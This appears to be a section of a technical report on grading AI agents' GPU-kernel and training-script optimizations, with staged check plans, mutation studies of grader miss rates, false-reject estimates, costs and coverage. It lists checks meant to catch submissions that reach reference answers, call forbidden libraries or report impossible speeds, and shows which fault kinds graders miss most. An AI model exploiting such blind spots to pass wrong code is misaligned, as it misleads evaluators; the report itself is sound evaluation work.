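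Optimization tasks should produce fewer undecided cases than bug fixes. A bug fix requires new behaviour, and the bug report often leaves details of it unspecified. An agent that speeds up a program can use the original as a reference, so any difference in behaviour is a fault unless the contract permits it. For larger programs, evaluators could use PatchDiff's method to look for such differences and add a clause to the contract whenever they can't decide whether one matters.

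### A grading plan for a kernel

This plan is for the sample softmax contract on an H100 GPU. Quick tests run early so that the grader spends little time on plainly wrong submissions.

1. Before the agent starts, run the planned inputs on several correct kernels and discard or repair any test that one of them fails. Time PyTorch's softmax with and without PyTorch's compiler, and use the faster version as the baseline.
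2. When the agent has finished, freeze the submission, draw new random seeds, and run the code where it can't reach the reference's answers or the clock.
3. Compare the outputs with the 64-bit reference, first on the ordinary random inputs and then on the targeted ones.
4. Check that unsupported lengths and number types raise errors, that the input stays unchanged, that a second call leaves the first output intact, and that repeated runs give identical bits.
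5. Run the submission on the 65,536 × 16,384 matrix and again on groups of 1,024 rows, and require the same results.
6. Test whether the output depends on forbidden library calls. Run a sanitizer, and repeat one test with free memory full of NaN.
7. Measure the speed with new values in every run, and check some of the outputs. The largest matrix requires the GPU to read and write 8.6 gigabytes, which takes at least 2.6 milliseconds, so investigate any shorter time.
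8. If the submission sets a record, time it again in a new session and have a person read the code.

The grader should reject a submission that fails any of steps 3 to 5. If there is a sanitizer warning or an impossible speed, the grader should investigate further before deciding.

### A grading plan for a training script

Suppose an agent has to speed up a fine-tuning script. The contract fixes the model, the data, the optimizer and the number of training tokens. The agent may change the kernels, how the work is divided among GPUs, and the precision of intermediate results. The average loss on held-out text may rise by at most 0.01. The script must also let the grader request the predictions and gradients for any batch, because the single-step checks need them.

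1. Train the reference with four seeds. Record how far the weights move, how much the losses vary, and how long training takes with the precision settings that the agent may use. Keep the resulting weights on another machine.
2. When the agent has finished, freeze its script and copy it to a clean machine. Choose a new seed and replace some of the training data, so that weights saved from an earlier run no longer match.
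3. On a small copy of the model, change later tokens, split a batch into parts with unequal numbers of tokens, and compare one GPU with several.
4. On the full model, compare the loss and the gradients for one batch with the reference's.
5. Train for 50 steps from the reference's starting weights, on the same batches, and check that the losses stay within the range measured for the reference.
6. Run the whole script and measure the time from launch until the final weights are on disk. Count the tokens it processes.
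7. Load the weights into the reference's model code and measure the loss on held-out text that the agent has never seen.
8. If the script beats the best accepted time, repeat steps 6 and 7 with three more seeds, compare the average loss with the reference's, and have a person read the changes before the speedup counts.

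## Measuring the grader's own errors and its cost

A grader is also a program, so its author can test it on submissions whose correct verdict is already known. The author needs to measure both how often it rejects mutants and how often it accepts correct programs, because a grader that rejects everything catches every mutant.

### Making mutants that count

To measure KernelBench's standard check, Du and colleagues started from correct CUDA kernels for 188 tasks. An AI model wrote the kernels, and the team checked them against the references. They then proceeded as follows:

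1. They applied 124 rewriting rules, each of which makes one small change, such as deleting a barrier or storing a result in 16 bits. This produced 10,303 mutants.
2. They discarded 1,594 mutants that didn't compile.
3. They discarded another 456 whose compiled code was identical to the original's or to another mutant's.
4. For each of the remaining 8,253, they searched for an input on which the mutant fails and the correct kernel passes. They found one for 7,384.

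The search in step 4 is necessary because some mutants are harmless. For example, a mutant may only swap which block handles which piece of work, and a grader is right to accept it. Other mutants have real faults that no comparison of outputs can expose, such as a write into unused memory. Du and colleagues excluded the 869 mutants for which they found no input that exposed a difference in output. The standard check missed 1,248 of the other 7,384, or 16.9%. If all 869 were real faults, it would have missed 25.7% of the combined 8,253.

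The miss rate depends heavily on the kind of fault:

| Kind of fault | Example | Missed by the standard check |
|---|---|---|
| arithmetic | plus changed to minus | 8.7% |
| indexing | two axes swapped | 14.4% |
| meaning of the operation | wrong choice when two maxima tie | 14.9% |
| boundary | no guard at the edge of an array | 22.9% |
| synchronization | barrier removed | 27.8% |
| precision | running total kept in 16 bits | 78.6% |

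Nearly half of the mutants had arithmetic faults, which are the easiest to catch. If all six kinds of fault had equal weight, the miss rate would be 27.9% instead of 16.9%. A grader's author should therefore report the miss rate for each kind. The rate for synchronization faults is probably too low, because the team counted a mutant with a race only if the race produced a wrong output on their GPU.

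The share of faults the check missed also varied by task. It was below 10% on half of the tasks but 40% to 73% on some, mostly transposed convolutions and reductions. By measuring each task separately, the author can see which ones need better inputs.

### Why 77 missed mutants out of 616 is only a rough rate

For *KernelMutate*, Li and colleagues made 1,646 mutants from 90 kernels that earlier evaluations had accepted, and tested them with five ordinary draws at a tolerance of 0.01.

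| Outcome | Mutants |
|---|---|
| excluded because the unmodified kernel failed its own test | 441 |
| excluded because the mutant didn't compile, or for other reasons | 130 |
| shown to behave like the original in this test setup | 9 |
| caught by the five draws | 539 |
| missed by the five draws, but later shown to differ from the original | 77 |
| unresolved | 450 |

The team showed that 616 mutants differ from the original. The five draws caught 539 of these and missed 77, or 12.5%. The true miss rate could be higher, because another 450 mutants are unresolved. The team tried up to 32 further inputs on each mutant that survived the draws, and then up to 103 more, but the mutants that showed no difference may still differ on other inputs. If all 450 were faulty, the five draws would have missed 527 of 1,066, or 49%.

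Some of the 77 may not be grading errors, because the later searches compared each mutant with the original kernel instead of the reference. Suppose the reference returns 1, the original 1.019 and the mutant 0.981. Both kernels are within tolerance of the reference, but they differ from each other by 0.038, which is more than the tolerance. The search would count this mutant as missed, although the grader applied its rule correctly. Two of the 77 differed only on 16-bit inputs, which the five draws didn't include.

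The rate is therefore hard to compare with Du and colleagues' 16.9%, but the same kinds of faults went undetected in both studies. The five draws missed 11% to 12% of the resolved arithmetic and parallelism faults in *KernelMutate*, but 10 of 23 (43%) faults in numerical details such as precision and small constants. For 69 of the 77 missed mutants, the input that exposed the difference had specially structured values.

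The 441 exclusions in the first row come from only 22 of the 90 starting kernels. Eight of those 22 returned outputs that didn't match the reference, although an earlier evaluation had accepted them. A grader's author should check the original programs before making mutants.

Mutants also differ from submissions that an agent has adapted to the grader. Du and colleagues asked a model to write optimized kernels for 60 tasks and found three wrong ones. One didn't compile, and the other two had the kinds of faults that their mutation rules produce. This is encouraging, but two faults are too few to show that mutants resemble agents' mistakes.

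### Alarms on correct programs

The correct programs in the test set should resemble good submissions. They should add numbers in different orders, divide the work differently and include some very fast code. There should also be many of them, because a grader that accepts all 16 correct programs in a test set could still have a false-reject rate of up to 17%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 correct programs with none rejected, assuming they are a random sample of the correct programs that agents write.

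Li and colleagues ran their full suite on the 16 kernels labelled correct in the collection from *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*. It flagged seven, as did boundary values alone, while five ordinary draws flagged none. The full suite's alarms came from 14 tests with numbers close to overflow. In six of these tests, NaN appeared in different places in the two outputs, and in the other eight, the outputs differed by more than the tolerance.

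Nobody knows whether the seven alarms were false. If they all were, the false-reject rate would be 7 of 16, which is very high. The team didn't save the outputs, so they couldn't tell how large the differences were. A grader should save the input and both outputs for every alarm. The author can then check whether the contract covers such large numbers, and relabel the kernel if it does or drop the test if it doesn't.

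*KernelAudit* (Li et al.) reports how six existing graders treated the 172 records that passed its own audit. Each grader rejected between 9 and 21 of them, or 5.2% to 12.2%. The grader with the tightest tolerance, robust-kbench, rejected the most. Not all of these rejections are clear comparison errors, because some graders couldn't run the code, and human reviewers found faults in 3 of 47 sampled records that the audit had passed.

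### How picking the fastest attempt multiplies errors

The share of wrong programs that a grader accepts also depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. If 30% of attempts are wrong and the grader misses 16.9% of those, each attempt has about a 5% chance of being both wrong and accepted. With n independent attempts, each with a chance p, the probability that at least one is wrong and accepted is

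1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.05 and n = 20, this is 64%.

If an evaluator keeps only the fastest accepted program, the chance that it is wrong depends on how fast wrong programs are compared with correct ones. If wrong programs are no faster, the winner is wrong about 7% of the time, the share of wrong programs among those accepted. If every wrong program is faster than every correct one, the winner is wrong 64% of the time. The true rate is probably between these two, because wrong programs can save time by skipping work. To keep the worst case below 5%, p must be below about 1 in 390 for 20 attempts and 1 in 5,850 for the 300 attempts that METR gave most models.

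The formula assumes that attempts go wrong independently, but attempts by one model at one task often share a mistake. In the extreme case, the model would submit only wrong programs that the grader accepts on 5% of tasks, and only correct programs on the rest. Then 5% of tasks would have a wrong winner, not 64%. But on those tasks, rejecting the winner and taking the next fastest program wouldn't help, because that program would be wrong too.

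In *KernelAudit*, Li and colleagues used each of the six graders to select one of five kernels per task, either the first accepted kernel or the fastest accepted one. By the audit's own labels, selecting the fastest instead of the first reduced the share of tasks with a faulty selection by 1.7 percentage points on average. (The paper's figure of 0.8 points also averages in selections by the audit, which contain no faults by definition.) This is the opposite of what the selection argument predicts, but the test is very weak because only 68 of the 1,160 kernels had a usable speed measurement. When no accepted kernel for a task had one, the procedure took the first.

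An evaluator can limit the effect of the grader's errors with little computation by running the compute-heavy checks on the accepted programs, from fastest to slowest, and stopping at the first program that passes. This gives the same winner as running those checks on every accepted program.

### What the checks cost

| Check | Time per 1,000 programs | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| five ordinary draws | 24.7 hours | *KernelMutate*'s 838 kernels; testing stops at the first failure |
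| directed suite | 57.5 hours | the same 838 kernels |
| full suite | 77.7 hours | the same 838 kernels |
| 32 ordinary draws | 87.0 hours | the same 838 kernels |
| Compute Sanitizer | 89.1 hours | the 778 kernels that ran; 82.7 hours if averaged over all 838 |
| *KernelAudit* | about 17 hours at the median | 729 runs with a median of 1.0 minute; 5% took more than 18 minutes, so the true total is higher |
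| Racer | 1.5 to 8.4 hours | 38 kernels proved equivalent; excludes timeouts and the work of setting up each comparison |
| KernelArmor | 191 to 397 hours, and about $3,580 | averages of 11.5 minutes on SOL-ExecBench and 23.8 minutes on KernelBench |

These hours come from different machines. Li and colleagues used a data-centre GPU for *KernelMutate*, while Racer and KernelArmor run mostly on ordinary processors.

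The full suite takes less time than 32 ordinary draws, even though both plan 32 runs per kernel. One reason is that testing stops at the first failure, and the full suite failed 83% of the kernels while the ordinary draws failed 21%. The suite's total also leaves out eight planned runs that don't affect the verdict. Grading mostly correct programs would take more than 77.7 hours because testing would stop early less often. The first run of each kernel accounts for 13.4 of the 24.7 hours for five draws, so using fewer inputs doesn't reduce the time proportionally.

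The directed suite selects tests based on patterns in the source code and on which tests previously exposed similar mutants. It flagged the same 692 kernels as the full suite at 26% lower cost. However, for 16 of them it found a failure only on 16-bit inputs, while the full suite found one on 32-bit inputs. Under a contract that covers only 32-bit inputs, the directed suite would catch 297 kernels and the full suite 313.

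Vu and Tan report that Racer took 5.5 seconds on average to check a kernel at its original shape. The average rose to 14.3 seconds when they doubled one dimension and 30.3 seconds when they quadrupled it. They stopped any check after 600 seconds. Racer runs quickly, but someone has to supply the reference and the launch settings, and inspect the results that remain unknown.

KernelArmor is by far the most expensive tool in the table. Chatterjee and colleagues estimate that an average implementation uses about 290,000 tokens and costs $3.58, or about 183,000 tokens and $2.26 per kernel. KernelBench solutions took longer than SOL-ExecBench ones, although their code is much shorter, partly because 60 of them used all 12 permitted rounds without a proof. Inside an agent's optimization loop, KernelArmor ran for a median of 1.45 hours per attempt and a maximum of 5.3 hours.

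Testing the grader takes comparatively little compute. Du and colleagues' whole study took around 30 GPU-hours. They compiled the mutants with NVIDIA's runtime compiler, which takes 84 milliseconds per mutant, or about 14 minutes for all 10,303. PyTorch's usual route takes about 200 seconds per mutant, which would have added up to 24 days.

#### The human cost

None of these studies measured how long people need to write contracts and references. Li and colleagues say so in *KernelAudit*, but they do report how often reviewers disagreed. Two reviewers judged 450 kernels independently, and a third person had to settle 102 (23%). Most of the disputes were about delegation. The reviewers agreed on whether the output was correct at least 91% of the time. A contract that lists the permitted library calls could prevent many of these disputes, and evaluators can reuse it for every later model.

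### A staged plan for 1,000 submissions

Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts at each of 50 tasks, and 300 of the 1,000 submissions give wrong results. The grader first runs the checks that need little compute on every submission. It then runs the compute-heavy checks only on programs that would set a task's record, starting with the fastest and moving to the next fastest if one fails.

| Checks | Programs checked | Machine hours | Wrong programs still accepted | Tasks with a wrong winner, at worst |
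|---|---|---|---|---|
| five ordinary draws | 1,000 | 24.7 | 51 | 32 of 50 |
| two chosen inputs per task | 751 | 18.5 | 16 | 14 of 50 |
| full suite, sanitizer, KernelArmor and human readers | about 63 | 35.5 | about 3 | 3 of 50 |
| **Total** | | **about 79** | | |

The last column assumes that attempts are independent and that wrong programs are always the fastest. The catch rates for the first two rows come from Du and colleagues' measurements on mutants. The ordinary draws caught 83.1% of mutants, and two chosen inputs caught 94.8% of mutants that hadn't influenced the choice. The plan assumes that the chosen inputs cost no more per program than five ordinary draws.

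Nobody has measured what share of the remaining faults the expensive checks would catch, so the 80% in the table is an assumption. If they caught 50%, about 7 tasks could have a wrong winner instead of 3.

KernelArmor takes 25 of the 79 hours and costs about $226. Running every check on all 1,000 submissions would take about 613 hours and cost $3,580. The staged plan yields the same winners in about an eighth of the machine time.

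The human work takes longer than the computation. If two people each spend half an hour on each of the 63 programs and a third person settles 23% of them, the reading takes about 70 hours. At two hours per task, writing the contracts takes another 100 hours. The half hour and the two hours are guesses, but the human work would still take longer even if both were halved.

If the grader accepted all 300 correct test programs, its false-reject rate is probably below 1%, so it should wrongly reject at most about 7 of the 700 correct submissions. With about 14 correct attempts per task, losing one at random rarely matters. But false rejects are unlikely to be random. If a test wrongly fails a particular optimization, the grader may reject the fastest correct programs for that task and keep the slow ones.

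The plan covers only wrong results. If the contract forbids library calls, the grader should also test for delegation after the chosen inputs, which would add about 12 hours at *KernelAudit*'s median running time. The plan is also suitable only for picking winners. When verdicts are used as training rewards, every verdict matters, and about 2% of the programs accepted after the chosen inputs would still be wrong.

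### The price in coverage

A strict grader may accept nothing for some tasks. In *KernelAudit*'s selection experiment on 232 tasks, Li and colleagues selected the first kernel that each existing grader accepted. For the audit, they selected the fastest accepted kernel with a usable speed measurement, or the first accepted kernel if none had one. Human reviewers then judged the selections.

| Grader | Tasks with a selected kernel | Faulty selections | Other selections |
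|---|---|---|---|
| KernelAudit | 62 (26.7%) | 1 or 2 (1.6–3.2%) | 60 or 61 |
| CUDA-Agent | 93 (40.1%) | 14 (15.1%) | 79 |
| MusaCoder | 167 (72.0%) | 50 (29.9%) | 117 |
| DeepReinforce | 171 (73.7%) | 52 (30.4%) | 119 |
| robust-kbench | 173 (74.6%) | 70 (40.5%) | 103 |
| KernelBench | 183 (78.9%) | 64 (35.0%) | 119 |
| KernelGYM | 210 (90.5%) | 73 (34.8%) | 137 |

KernelAudit's result is a range because nobody reviewed one of the kernels it selected. KernelGYM delivered about 76 more acceptable kernels than KernelAudit, but also about 72 more faulty ones. That may be worthwhile if someone will check the kernels again, but not if they go straight into use. DeepReinforce's grader did better than robust-kbench on both measures, delivering more acceptable kernels and fewer faulty ones.

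KernelAudit's low coverage comes mostly from undecided cases. Of the 1,160 candidates, it accepted 184, rejected 187 and left 789 undecided. For most candidates, the team relied on saved results from earlier runs, some of them incomplete. In the separate audit of 716 records, checks most often went unresolved because the reference's own rounding error was too large to set a tolerance. Other causes included timeouts, missing or broken files, and weights that the tool couldn't match between the two programs.

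Someone designing a new grader can avoid many of these problems more easily than someone auditing other people's code. The designer can drop tasks with an inaccurate reference, specify how a submission must store its weights, and allow more time. Coverage should then be well above 26.7%, though nobody has tested by how much.

Undecided submissions also lower the score if an evaluator counts every task without an accepted kernel as no speedup. The evaluator can instead report two scores, one that counts undecided submissions as no speedup and one that counts them at their measured speed. If the two scores differ widely, people should review the fastest undecided submissions before anyone relies on either.
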